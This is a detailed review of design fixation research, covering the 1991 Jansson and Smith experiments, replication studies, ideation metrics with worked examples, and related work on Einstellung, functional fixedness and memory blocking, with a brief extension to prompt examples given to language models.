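# Design fixation: how example solutions shape what people and language models produce

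## What design fixation is and how it was first shown

Design fixation occurs when a person unintentionally sticks to the features or approach of a known solution, which limits the solutions they produce. For example, an engineer who sketches bicycle racks for a car after seeing a drawing of one tends to copy parts of it, including faulty ones, and to overlook other ways of carrying a bicycle. She usually doesn't notice that she is doing this. Psychologists and design researchers have studied the effect for more than thirty years, mostly in people who design physical products. The name comes from *Design Fixation*, a 1991 paper by David Jansson and Steven Smith in the journal *Design Studies*.

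Jansson and Smith described design fixation as "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits the output of conceptual design, the early stage when a designer is still deciding what sort of thing to make. A page later, they called this adherence "blind, and sometimes counterproductive", a wording quoted in *How Visualization Designers Perceive and Use Inspiration* (2025). Some later definitions require the effect to do harm, while others require only that it be unintended. Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, leave harm out because whether a narrowed search is bad depends on who is judging. They also widen the cause from example solutions to any earlier experience, knowledge or assumption that biases a designer without the designer knowing it. Both kinds of definition require the effect to be unintended,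 so a designer who studies a rack, decides that its clamp is sound and reuses it on purpose is not fixated, though her sketch may look exactly like a fixated designer's.

The idea has older roots in experiments with puzzles. Maier (1931) and Duncker (1945) demonstrated functional fixedness, which is difficulty in seeing a use for an object other than its usual one. In one such puzzle, the solver has to use a pair of pliers as the weight of a pendulum, and anyone who sees the pliers only as a gripping tool cannot solve it. Einstellung, from a German word for a mental set, is the tendency to keep using a familiar method when a simpler or better one is available. Luchins (1942) produced it with arithmetic problems about water jars.

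Smith, in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, reprints ten of the jar problems. In the first, the jars hold 8, 35 and 3 units and the solver has to measure out 21. The solver can fill the 35, pour off 8, then pour off 3 twice, which leaves 21. The same method works for the next eight problems. In the ninth, with jars of 14, 36 and 8 and a target of 6, pouring 8 out of the 14 gives the answer at once, but people go on using the longer method. In the tenth, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the longer method fails because it yields 42, while 28 minus 3 gives the answer. Many of Luchins's participants said problems of this last type could not be solved, according to Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly in *Computer-based ‘mental set’ tasks*. A comparison group given only such a problem solved it quickly.

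Design fixation probably took its name from functional fixedness, but Neroni and colleagues argue that it has more in common with Einstellung. A fixated designer usually knows what the thing must do but cannot think past one way of doing it. She seldom has trouble finding a new use for a given object, which is the difficulty in functional fixedness. Smith also relates design fixation to memory blocking, in which someone fails to retrieve one idea because a recently activated idea keeps coming to mind instead. For example, someone trying to recall the capital of Australia may keep thinking of "Sydney" and be unable to recall "Canberra" until they stop.

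### One problem, two groups

Luchins needed a comparison group to show that the last jar problem was easy in itself. Jansson and Smith needed one for a similar reason, and their setup has become the standard experiment in the field.

The experimenter randomly assigns participants to two groups, and everyone sketches several solutions to the same design problem. The control group sees only the problem. The other group, which Jansson and Smith called the fixation group, also sees a picture of an example solution. The researchers then count how often features of the example appear in each group's sketches.

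One measure is feature repetition, which counts the features of the example solution that appear in a person's output. A straw is an obvious thing to put in a lidded cup, so some people will draw one without having seen the example, and the control group shows how many. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 per cent of the designs in the fixation group have a straw and 15 per cent of those in the control group do. Repetition above baseline is then 35 percentage points, and only this difference can count as an effect of the example. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the groups should not differ much in anything else.

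Researchers also measure the ideas themselves. Fluency is the number of distinct ideas a person produces, and variety is the number of different kinds of idea. Novelty is how rare an idea is among all the ideas produced for the same problem. Quality is how well raters judge that an idea meets the requirements of the problem. (Papers from the 1990s tend to use "flexibility" for variety and "originality" for novelty.) A person can repeat a feature and still produce varied ideas, for example by putting the same straw into six cups that otherwise have nothing in common. Researchers therefore need to find a loss of variety to show that the search itself has narrowed.

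Jansson and Smith chose examples with deliberately bad features, some of which openly contradicted the brief. Crilly and Cardoso explain that a participant who repeats a good feature may have judged it good, whereas one who repeats a feature that defeats the purpose of the design presumably didn't mean to. This inference is uncertain because the participant may not have seen that the feature was bad. One of the 1991 experiments partly addresses this problem.

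### The rack, the cups and the engineers

The participants in most of the 1991 experiments were engineering design students working alone. In Smith's account, students who had seen the picture repeatedly produced as many designs as those who had not, but their designs were "far more likely" to incorporate its features. Smith gives no percentages for this difference, so his account indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

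Jansson and Smith's first problem was to design a bicycle rack for a car, and they expected that a sample design would restrict the range of ideas. According to a reader's outline of their paper on a Chinese mind-mapping site, 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), they counted the designs and how many of these were top-mounted, used suction cups or had railings for the tyres. These counts are sensible because they cover both a whole approach and individual parts. A student who copies the top-mounted approach rules out the back of the car without considering it, while suction cups and tyre railings could appear in several kinds of rack. None of the three features is absurd, so the rack problem is better evidence that people copy features from an example than that they copy its faults.

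The measuring cup for the blind is a cleaner case. A cook who cannot see the liquid reach the line needs another way to stop at the right amount. The example cup should have had an overflow device for this, but it didn't, and students who saw it were likely to leave the device out of their own designs too. People also forget things without seeing a flawed example, so the comparison with students who saw no example is especially important here. The 31 participants all came from a senior-level mechanical engineering design course, with 15 in the control group and 16 in the fixation group. These numbers come from a reader's outline, which is less reliable than Smith's own account.

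For the spill-proof coffee cup, the researchers went further and told the students what was wrong with the example. cmudrc's *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, an entry in a catalogue of design problems for experiments, reconstructs the brief. The cup had to be inexpensive, disposable, durable enough for its job, and usable with one hand. It could not have a straw or mouthpiece. The example had both, and its straw leaked. According to the outline, the researchers counted the total number of designs and how many would leak, how many had straws, and how many had mouthpieces. Students who had seen the example still included straws and mouthpieces in their designs.

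People remember the paper, reasonably, for showing that students drew mouthpieces despite a written ban on them. A student who leaves out an overflow device may never have thought of one, but these students had been told not to use mouthpieces, so the argument that they merely failed to recognise the flaw is much weaker. However, the ban covered only a handful of named features in one task, so the result doesn't show that warnings never work.

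The evidence so far concerns copying, but Jansson and Smith also scored one set of designs for fluency, flexibility, originality and practicality. Smith reports that the fixation group's designs were less creative, and *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) specifies that flexibility and originality suffered. This matters because the definition of fixation requires that adherence limit what a person produces. If the students who saw the picture had copied its straw but produced as wide a range of designs as everyone else, the experiment would have shown little more than imitation.

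In the last study, the researchers tested working engineers instead of students. According to the outline, there were thirteen volunteers, all from the structural design department of a large corporation in Fort Worth, Texas. The researchers sent the head of the department the materials, with cover sheets explaining the study and a questionnaire about the engineers' work. Smith reports that the professionals showed the effect too. (He numbers this study as the fifth, though most accounts of the paper describe four experiments.) If the volunteers were split evenly, each group had only six or seven people, which is enough to cast doubt on the idea that only beginners fixate but far too few to compare professionals with students.

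Perttula and Liikkanen (2006) point out in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* that participants in studies of this type typically produced three or four ideas each. This limits what the experiments can show. People usually begin with whatever comes most easily, so the experiments captured only the very start of the search, and a designer who kept working for an afternoon might well move away from the example.

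The other limit is the control group. In *Design fixation from initial examples*, Leahy, Daly and colleagues observe that Jansson and Smith's control participants showed less fixation on an example that only the other group had seen. The control participants may have been fixated on their own first ideas instead. The experiment therefore measures how much a given example adds to fixation, but not how fixated people are overall, and the control group can't be assumed to be free of fixation.

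### The first attempts to repeat it

Early attempts to replicate this finding went badly. Much of the work came from the University of Sydney. Purcell and Gero (1992), in *Effects of examples on the results of a design activity*, varied the example that designers saw and found that a picture of an unfamiliar design had no effect. Among equally familiar pictures, they found both fixation and increased variety. Verbal descriptions of two of the designs also had effects, but much weaker ones than the pictures that caused fixation.

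A year later, in *Fixation Effects: Do They Exist in Design Problem Solving?*, the same group (Purcell, Williams and colleagues, 1993) described the attempts so far to replicate the 1991 result as "largely unsuccessful". The apparent fixation seen under some conditions was closely related to the designers' prior familiarity with existing solutions to the problem.

Familiarity with an example can distort the results of a fixation experiment. Someone who has seen many roof racks may draw one even without being shown a picture. A control group accounts for this, because its members have seen the same racks. But familiarity may also determine whether the picture has any effect. If an example can only activate what a designer already knows, an unfamiliar design will have no effect, and an experimenter who uses one will conclude that fixation does not exist.

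Purcell and colleagues could not yet tell which of several differences explained the failures. The earlier replication had also used designers from a different discipline and with a different level of experience than Jansson and Smith's. They therefore set up an experiment to separate the effects of these differences. It used one of the original 1991 problems, chosen to control for familiarity with existing solutions, and two pictures, the original example and a new one. The participants were designers of the same discipline and level of experience as in the original study, along with designers from other disciplines.

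Designers from the original discipline showed clear fixation when they saw the original picture and none when they saw the new one. Designers from other disciplines showed no fixation with either picture.

This result both supports the 1991 finding and severely restricts it. A separate group had recreated the original conditions and got the original effect, so it is hard to dismiss Jansson and Smith's result as an accident of one laboratory. But the same experiment rules out the broader claim that any example will fixate any designer. Purcell and colleagues suggested that fixation depends on a match between the principles at work in the example and the designer's discipline. Perttula and Liikkanen, reviewing the whole series of Sydney studies, came to much the same view. They concluded that designers repeated the principle behind an example more than its appearance, and only when the principle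 belonged to their own expertise. In their own experiment, examples built on common ideas produced the most repetition. Jansson and Smith had allowed for this near the end of their paper, where they wrote that "designers can see new configurations based on what they know."

The Sydney group was still cautious in 1996, when Purcell and Gero wrote in *Design and other types of fixation* that there had been little systematic evidence on whether design fixation occurs and under what conditions.

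Some support had also come from outside engineering, in work by one of the original researchers. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) asked people to invent toys or to draw creatures that might live on a planet like Earth. Half of them first saw three examples with three features in common. The example creatures all had four legs, two antennae and a tail, and the example toys were all electronic, needed physical exertion and used a ball. People who saw the examples had as many ideas as those who did not, but their ideas were far more likely to contain the shared features. No one has professional expertise in alien animals, so such expertise cannot be a strict condition for the effect. Four legs and a tail are very familiar features, however, so the creature results are consistent with the rack results on the role of familiarity.

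Design fixation has since been replicated across several design disciplines, according to *How Visualization Designers Perceive and Use Inspiration*. Crilly and Cardoso consider the research productive, but they complain that researchers have seldom questioned their own concepts and methods, and that most studies still focus on the early generation of ideas for physical or mechanical products. Jansson and Smith found in 1991 that both groups produced equal numbers of designs, but Neroni and colleagues report that people who see an example often produce fewer.

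The evidence therefore supports a conditional claim. When an example rests on principles a designer already knows well, its features, including the faulty ones, appear more often in her work. The size of the increase, and whether there is one at all, depends on the combination of example and designer. A study that finds no fixation with one picture, or a great deal of it, therefore tells us little about the next picture.

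### The terms carried over to AI

Researchers now apply the concept to people who work with AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* adapts the experimental methods of design research and, like most work since 1991, measures fixation by how much participants directly copy features of an example. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) lists design fixation as one of the human bottlenecks in innovating with AI.

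A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions or write prose and code. A prompt example is a sample output included in the text given to a language model to illustrate the kind of output wanted. An AI draft is output from an AI system that a person then reviews, edits or approves. The delegator is the person who handed over the task and judges the result.

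A language model given an example in its prompt is in roughly the same position as Jansson and Smith's fixation group, which received a design brief and a sample solution. Someone who delegates a task to an AI and gets a draft back is in a similar position, except that they can simply approve the draft, whereas the 1991 students who saw the leaky cup had to design their own.

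## How fixation is measured and told apart from sensible reuse

Researchers need consistent measures to compare people who have seen an example with people who haven't. A widely used set, from *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness* (Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith, 2003), consists of quantity (usually called fluency in fixation research), quality, novelty and variety. Quantity and variety apply to a whole session, while novelty and quality apply to each idea, according to a passage from the paper reproduced in *Ideation metrics* (2012), a design blog's note on it. Fixation researchers also measure feature repetition.

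### Where one idea ends

All these measures start from a count of ideas, so researchers must decide what counts as one idea on a page of sketches. Some leave that decision to the participants. Perttula and Liikkanen gave people separate frames to draw in and counted each used frame as an idea, even if it held only part of a solution.

Other studies have raters decide what counts as a separate idea. *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies* (Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly, 2018) reports an experiment in which first-year engineering students at Cambridge had to find ways to spare a growing person from owning a series of ever-larger bicycles. The raters counted any understandable solution, sketched or written, as an idea. They counted several suggestions as one idea if all of them could be used on the same bicycle without interfering with each other. They counted two suggestions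 for the same part, such as two different frames, as two ideas.

Some researchers also remove repeats when they count ideas. *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments* (2017) distinguishes a total count from a non-redundant count, which leaves out ideas that match the example or the person's own earlier ideas. The non-redundant count mixes fluency with repetition, so a low score could mean that a person had few ideas or that they had many and some were repeats.

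### The formulas and a small example

In an invented study, Ana and Ben each design a spill-proof coffee cup. Only Ana has seen an example cup. The researchers track five features of the example: a snap-on lid, a straw, a mouthpiece, a cardboard sleeve and a tapered base.

Ana draws four cups. Three have lids, one with a straight straw, one with a bendable straw and one with a mouthpiece. The fourth has no lid, but a weight in the bottom keeps it upright. Ben has five ideas: a cup with a lid and a sleeve, a cup with a very wide foot, a cup that grips the table by suction, a soft pouch, and a cup with a sponge inside that holds the coffee until someone sucks it out.

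The raters sort the nine ideas by how they prevent a spill. Four cover the opening, three steady the cup, one is a pouch and one is a sponge.

| Measure | Formula | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | n | 4 | 5 |
| Variety | k | 2 | 4 |
| Novelty, averaged over the person's ideas | 1 − c/N for each idea | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Share of ideas containing an example feature | r/n | 3/4 = 75% | 1/5 = 20% |
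| Share of the example's features used at least once | u/m | 3/5 = 60% | 2/5 = 40% |

Here n is the number of distinct ideas a person has, and k is the number of kinds among them. N is the number of ideas from everyone, and c is the number of those of the same kind as the idea in question. Of the person's n ideas, r contain at least one feature of the example. The researchers track m features, and u of them appear in the person's work.

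An idea's novelty score is 1 minus the share of the nine ideas that are of the same kind. Four ideas cover the opening, so each scores 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. The three ideas for steadying the cup score 0.67 each, and the pouch and the sponge score 0.89 each. Ana's average is 0.58 because three of her four ideas cover the opening.

The last two rows of the table can differ widely for the same person. Someone who puts the same straw in ten otherwise different cups scores 100 per cent on the share of ideas but 20 per cent on the share of features, because the first measures how often she returned to the example and the second measures how much of it she took. Both shares also depend on what the raters count as separate ideas. If they treat Ana's two straw cups as one idea, her fluency falls to 3 and her share of ideas with an example feature falls from 75 to 67 per cent.

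Researchers disagree about some of these measures. *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity* criticises the lack of an established novelty score for a whole set of ideas and the lack of a clear method for deciding when two ideas differ. The average in the table is one way to score a set, but someone looking for a single breakthrough might prefer to score only each person's most novel idea. In *Refined metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness*, Nelson, Wilson and colleagues describe flaws in the variety measure and propose a replacement.

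Variety also depends on how finely the raters divide a design. Perttula and Liikkanen asked people to design devices that water houseplants while their owner is away. They split each device into four jobs (holding the water, regulating it, moving it and supplying energy) and added up the different solutions each person found for each job, so someone with nine ideas can easily score 13 for variety.

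### Checking the raters

Two people looking at a poor sketch may not agree that it contains a straw. The usual check is for both to score the same ideas without consulting each other and then to calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement matters most for rare features. Suppose two raters each find a straw in 10 of 100 ideas and give the same verdict on 90 of the 100. If each had picked 10 ideas at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Only five ideas contain a straw according to both raters.

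In the first of the two bicycle experiments, three raters scored the ideas without knowing which group each came from. They divided most of the ideas among themselves, which made it impossible to calculate their agreement. In the second experiment, two raters scored every idea. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.77 for features such as rotating joints to 0.93 for whether an idea was a bicycle at all. These values are high, but the raters had first identified ideas on which their scores differed in many respects and resolved those disagreements.

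### Why 89 per cent is not the effect

In the first bicycle experiment, 168 students in six groups had ten minutes to record their ideas. Five groups saw an annotated sketch of a modular bicycle, with parts that a rider could swap for larger ones, and the sixth was the control group. The five differed only in whether the researchers told them to use or avoid the example's features, and this made no difference to the type of idea they drew.

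On average, 89 per cent of the ideas in the groups that saw the sketch were bicycles, compared with 60 per cent in the control group, where a high share is expected because the problem is about bicycles. The example can therefore account for only 29 percentage points, and quoting the 89 per cent alone would make the effect look about three times as large.

The raw counts show that the 29 points came from students who saw the bicycle sketch recording very few alternatives, not from their drawing more bicycles. The 28 control participants had 27 ideas that weren't bicycles, such as other vehicles or policies to discourage people from buying bikes. The 136 students who had seen the sketch and produced usable ideas had 23 between them. Control participants drew 1.43 bicycles each, while the averages in the other groups ranged from 1.15 to 1.33. The paper's text states that the control group drew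 fewer bicycles, but its table contradicts this. *To copy or not to copy* (Vasconcelos, Chen and colleagues, 2016), an earlier report on the same data, found no significant difference in the number.

The result also depends on which features the researchers count. They tracked five parts of the example, including an hourglass-shaped frame and wheels with bendable spokes. Among students who saw the sketch without instructions about copying, 11 per cent of ideas contained at least one of these parts, compared with 12 per cent in the control group. By this measure there was no fixation, although 90 per cent of the same students' ideas were bicycles.

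In the second experiment the example was a telescopic bicycle. Among students who saw it without instructions, 36 per cent of ideas contained a part the researchers were tracking. The control figure was also 36 per cent, so the result does not by itself show copying. One of the tracked parts was an extendable component, an obvious solution that students drew whether or not they had seen the example. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers consider how common and how detailed a feature is, and perhaps report results separately for each type.

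### Copying that makes sense

A control group shows that an example changed what people drew, but not whether the change was a mistake. An engineer who deliberately reuses a clamp that works well gets the same score for feature repetition as one who repeats it because of fixation. Perttula and Liikkanen describe a common case in which a designer makes progress by solving one part of a problem, then copies the remaining parts from earlier solutions to make a complete device.

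Planting flaws in the example, as Jansson and Smith did, helps to distinguish fixation from sensible reuse only if people notice the flaws. In *Following the wrong footsteps* (2005), an experiment on 89 non-experts, Chrysikou and Weisberg therefore gave one group a problematic example with a description of its problems. But someone who knows about a flaw may still accept it. She may, for example, tolerate a leaky straw because it lets her drink while walking.

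A feature that breaks the brief, like the forbidden straw in the 1991 cup experiment, is harder to explain as this kind of trade-off. A cup with a straw fails the brief however convenient it is, and raters can check for the straw without judging the cup's quality. Participants may still have understood the brief differently from the experimenter. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that an example can become part of how a person understands the problem, so someone who has seen a bicycle may believe she has been asked for one. Their own materials may have encouraged this by introducing the sketch as an example of how students should present their ideas.

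A larger limitation of planted flaws and broken rules is that they detect only bad copying. A bicycle was a valid answer to the bicycle problem, and no rule forbade one. The harm in that experiment was that students left out alternatives they might otherwise have recorded, which only a comparison with the control group could reveal.

Quality ratings have the same limitation. They can show that a copied design works, in which case the copying may have been sensible, but raters can only score ideas that were produced. A good bicycle design gets a good score whether or not its designer considered other approaches.

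Researchers can also ask people to think aloud. Perttula and Liikkanen recorded each time someone explicitly referred to an earlier idea when starting a new one. This happened for 64 per cent of the ideas in the group that saw examples and 57 per cent in the control group, where people could build only on their own ideas. Much reuse is evidently deliberate, even without an example. The method is less helpful for ideas that people didn't comment on, since they may have copied knowingly without saying so.

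None of these methods is enough alone. The most convincing evidence of fixation would be that people draw a forbidden feature much more often after seeing the example, and that their designs become less varied while the control group's don't. When people copy only good features and their designs stay varied, "reuse" is the better word.

### Conformity or sampling

Even a drop in variety has two possible explanations. The usual one is conformity, meaning that people unconsciously stick to the principles in the example. Perttula and Liikkanen proposed another, the sampling probability effect. People tend to think of the most common solutions first. If the examples include these, people who have seen the examples can't offer those solutions as new ideas and have to start with harder ones. They will seem less productive than the control group even though their thinking is unimpaired.

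The two explanations make different predictions. If people conform, the solutions in the examples should appear more often in their ideas than in the control group's. If sampling is the explanation, people who have seen examples should add fewer new kinds of solution but should not return to the examples unusually often.

Perttula and Liikkanen tested this with the plant-watering problem. Sixteen mechanical engineering students worked for 20 minutes each. Half of them had four varied examples to look at and were told not to replicate them as such. These students had 9.38 ideas on average, against 8.75 in the control group. They covered 6 kinds of solution that were not in the examples, while the control group covered 13. No solution from the examples was significantly more common in one group than in the other, so Perttula and Liikkanen concluded in favour of sampling.

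The gap between 6 and 13 is weaker evidence than it looks. Before any exclusions, the two groups covered almost the same number of kinds on average, 12.88 and 13.00. The control group's average and spread are identical before and after the exclusions, so the researchers appear to have removed the kinds found in the examples only from the score of the group that saw them. Yet control participants also drew separate water tanks and pumps, which were in the examples. Applying the same exclusion to both groups would probably remove much of the gap.

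The uneven scoring is defensible as a measure of what a person adds to a project that already has the examples, since a second drawing of a known pump adds nothing. But it can't show that anyone searched more narrowly. With eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate amount of conformity.

The bicycle results are hard to explain by sampling alone. If the sketch had merely used up the most obvious idea, students who saw it should have drawn fewer bicycles and more of other things, but they drew nearly as many bicycles and almost nothing else. The mechanisms they chose fit sampling better. Students who saw the telescopic bicycle averaged 0.41 telescopic ideas and 0.26 modular ones, while those who saw the modular bicycle averaged 0.58 telescopic ideas and 0.14 modular ones. They seem to have accepted that the answer was a bicycle and then avoided the mechanism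 they had been shown. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention sampling as one possible explanation, and students' growing suspicion of the example as another.

Deciding between the two accounts would require larger groups, with the same kinds of solution excluded for everyone. If people who saw the examples still covered fewer of the remaining kinds, sampling could not explain it. The order in which ideas appear would also help distinguish the accounts. Under sampling, people who have seen the obvious solutions should start roughly where control participants arrive after using them up, whereas people who conform should keep returning to the example. Perttula and Liikkanen recommended studying when particular ideas emerge.

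Researchers could also use examples built on rare ideas. Few people would have thought of these anyway, so showing them would use up little of what people could have come up with on their own. People who conformed to the example would then repeat the rare idea. If few people repeated it, however, the result would be ambiguous, because unfamiliar examples often produce little fixation.

### Drawing and writing

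Some apparent fixation may come from how people record their ideas. A sentence such as "rent a bike and change it every year" takes a few seconds to write, and an annotated sketch takes much longer. People who see an annotated sketch tend to produce annotated sketches, so they have time for fewer ideas.

*Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments* reports a reanalysis of three experiments to test this explanation. One experiment compared the bicycle study's control group with 27 students who had seen the modular bicycle without instructions about copying. The control group averaged 2.39 ideas each and the others 1.48. On average, control participants recorded 43 per cent of their ideas in words alone, against 2 per cent for the students who had seen the sketch, although the researchers had asked everyone for both words and drawings. The difference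 remained when the researchers counted only ideas for bicycles, so it didn't arise just because policies and services are hard to draw. This pattern appeared in two of the three experiments.

This could also account for part of the 29-point difference in bicycles. In the earlier report by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 16 of the 27 students recorded only one idea, compared with 11 of the 28 in the control group. If people sketch the most obvious idea first, those who run out of time after one sketch will have a high share of bicycles even if they had many other ideas in mind. The experiment can't show how much of the effect this explains.

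Drawings also make features easier to find. Someone who draws "a bike that grows with the child", rather than describing it in words, has to give the frame and saddle a shape, and that shape may match the example. This raises the repetition score of whichever group draws more. In the bicycle study it should have favoured a finding of fixation, which makes it more believable that the control group and the students without instructions did not differ in tracked parts.

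Researchers can fix both problems fairly simply by having everyone record ideas in the same format. They could also show the control group an annotated sketch of something unrelated.

### Puzzles that a computer can score

Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly (2017), in *Studying Design Fixation with a Computer-Based Task*, avoided raters by adapting a computer game in which players build bridges. Each bridge had to carry a train at the lowest possible cost. Players could attach beams to several anchor points, and the computer calculated the cost and tested whether the bridge held.

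The order of the bridges followed Luchins's water-jar problems. One group began with five bridges that stood up only if the player used every anchor point. Four later bridges could also be built that way, but leaving some anchor points unused was cheaper. The control group built the same bridges in a different order, starting with one the player could afford only by leaving some anchor points unused.

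Of the 18 people in the first group, 15 (83 per cent) used the expensive method at least once when a cheaper one was available, compared with 8 of 18 (44 per cent) in the control group. The first group used the expensive method on 47 per cent of such bridges, and the control group on 18 per cent. Half of the first group said afterwards that they had built their bridges automatically, compared with 11 per cent of the control group.

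This task makes it much easier to tell fixation from sensible reuse. Players had to build the cheapest bridge that worked, so repeating a more expensive method was a mistake, and no rater had to judge it. The computer also recorded every attempt. These records show that players in the control group more often started with a bridge that was too weak and strengthened it, which led to cheaper bridges than starting with a strong one and cutting its cost.

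The game's precision comes with a narrower scope. Players became stuck on a method they had worked out themselves, whereas in most fixation experiments the example comes from someone else. The control group also had relevant experience, since its members had learned from building their first bridge that anchor points were optional. And because the game has one goal and a known best answer, it can't measure the variety or novelty of ideas. Neroni and colleagues present it as a complement to sketching experiments, suited to the later stages of design, when the overall concept has already been chosen.

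## Why a seen example blocks other ideas

Psychologists have three main explanations for how a known solution, whether a person's own or someone else's, could keep people from finding others: Einstellung, functional fixedness and memory blocking. All three come from puzzles and memory tests. *How to effectively overcome fixation* (Wang, Okada and Takagi, 2023) reviewed 53 experiments on fixation, 28 of which used closed-ended problems, which have a limited number of correct solutions. Design briefs have no such limit, so an explanation that works for puzzles may not work for design tasks such as designing a bicycle rack.

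### A method that keeps working

Luchins's water jars are the founding demonstration of Einstellung. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, explain it with jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. If the jars are called A, B and C, the long method is:

B − A − 2C = 127 − 21 − (2 × 3) = 100

With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the same long method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does the shorter A − C (23 − 3). DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* includes this problem in a set of nine, after five that the long method solves.

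Sticking with the long method there takes only two extra pours, and it's reasonable to reuse a method that has just worked several times. The problem where the long method fails is better evidence of a block, because many of Luchins's participants called it insoluble.

If practice causes the block, more practice should make it worse, and Crooks and McNeil (2009) found that it did in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*. How a person understands the method may matter too. One solver might learn "B minus A minus two Cs", while another learns only to start with the biggest jar and take some away. In *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set*, Sovansky Winter and Ohlsson identified several common strategies and found that mental set was related to how specific a person's strategy was.

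A student who sees one drawing of a coffee cup has had no such practice, so the water-jar experiments don't obviously explain why she copies it. But she may have seen similar cups many times, and the drawing could remind her of a solution she already knows well. This would fit the Sydney experiments, in which designers fixated on the original example only when it matched their discipline. Einstellung can also explain why a designer whose usual approach has worked well becomes fixated without seeing any example.

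### Where chess players look

The water jar experiments show that people miss the shorter method, but not what they are doing while they miss it. To find out, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (*Why good thoughts block better ones*, 2008) recorded the eye movements of expert chess players.

Two groups had to find the shortest win in a chess position. In the first group's position, White could force checkmate in two ways. One took five moves and ended in a smothered mate, a pattern all good players know, in which a knight attacks a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The second group saw the same position with one black bishop on a different square, which prevented the smothered mate but left the three-move win available.

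*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that chess players in the first group quickly spotted the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter, but none of them found the three-move win. As they searched, their eyes kept returning to squares that mattered for the smothered mate, and they spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter win. Everyone in the second group found the three-move win. They began by looking about equally at both sets of squares and turned to the ones needed for that win shortly before announcing it.

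Bilalić and colleagues explain this as a loop. A player recognises something familiar, which activates her knowledge of how to deal with it. That knowledge directs her attention to whatever fits it, so most of what she notices confirms her first idea. She believes she is searching with an open mind because she isn't aware of what she has stopped looking at.

The effect can persist after the familiar solution is removed. In an earlier experiment, players who had missed the three-move win were given the same position with the bishop moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked. They found the three-move win in 78 seconds on average, compared with 37 seconds for experts of similar strength who had seen only the second position. The first group had already studied almost the same board, which should have made them faster.

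The two positions differ by a single piece, so the familiar solution almost certainly caused the failures. The eye movements are weaker evidence about how it did so. Players still thinking about a smothered mate will tend to look at the squares involved, so their gaze could be a result of the block rather than its cause.

Chess players can reject a familiar move when it is a blunder. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) tested 17 experts and 17 novices on four positions, each with a familiar-looking move in one corner of the board and a better move elsewhere. In one position, the familiar move was good but not the best. Eight players in each group chose it, and they kept looking at that corner until they answered, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away. In the other three positions, the familiar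 move was a blunder. None of the experts chose it, and most of the novices avoided it.

This comparison rests on a single position with a good familiar move, and everyone saw that position before the other three, so practice or some peculiarity of the position could explain part of the difference. But it makes sense that a blunder is easier to abandon, because a player who works out her opponent's reply sees that the move loses. A designer who sketches a cup with a leaky straw gets no such correction, because drawing the cup doesn't reveal the leak.

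People can also get stuck on something without looking at it for longer. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014), 60 students saw three letters in the middle of a screen and three more around them. They had to make a five-letter word from the middle letters and two of the outer ones. If the answer was TOUCH, for example, the middle letters might spell CUT or appear as the nonword TCU. Correct answers took 15.3 seconds on average when the middle letters spelled a word and 13.4 seconds when they didn't. Yet when the middle letters spelled a word, the students looked at them more briefly on each visit and spent longer on each visit to the outer letters.

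Ellis and Reingold suggest that a word is easy to hold in mind but hard to combine with other letters. Something similar could happen with an example solution. A designer may remember the arrangement of a cup, lid and straw as one thing and have trouble thinking about its parts separately, even if she barely looks at the drawing again.

### A box that could be a shelf

In Duncker's best-known demonstration of functional fixedness, people have to fix a candle to a wall with a few objects, including a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People find this difficult, and the usual explanation, given by Ellis and Reingold, is that seeing the box used as a container interferes with considering it as a shelf.

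Munoz-Rubke, Olson and colleagues (2018) tested the limits of this effect in *Functional fixedness in tool use*, with 153 students and six mechanical puzzles. Each puzzle came with three unfamiliar tools, one of which would solve it. Three groups first learned unhelpful uses for the tools, such as measuring length in centimetres with a tool they would need to prop something up. One group read about these uses, another watched a video and the third handled the tools. A fourth group learned the useful function, and a fifth had no training.

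The misleading knowledge made students get stuck on the simple puzzles, no matter how they had acquired it. The knowledge made no difference in the harder puzzles, possibly because students got stuck on those for other reasons. Students had two attempts at each puzzle, and Wang and colleagues report that the fixedness disappeared after a first failure. As in chess, people seem to let go of an idea more easily once they learn it doesn't work.

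As Neroni and colleagues argue, functional fixedness fits most design experiments poorly. For example, it doesn't explain why someone designing a bicycle rack would copy the suction cups from the example they were shown. It's more relevant when a designer has to build something from existing parts and associates each part with its usual use.

### Ideas that keep coming back

Memory blocking, as when "Sydney" keeps someone from recalling "Canberra", needs neither a practised method nor an object with a usual function.

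Smith and Blankenship (1989) produced such blocks with rebuses, puzzles in which the arrangement of words or pictures represents a phrase. For example, "you just me" stands for "just between you and me". They added misleading clues to some of the puzzles, and people initially solved fewer of these. When people returned to the unsolved puzzles after a delay, the groups that had forgotten more of the clues improved more, as one would expect if remembering the clues had blocked the solutions.

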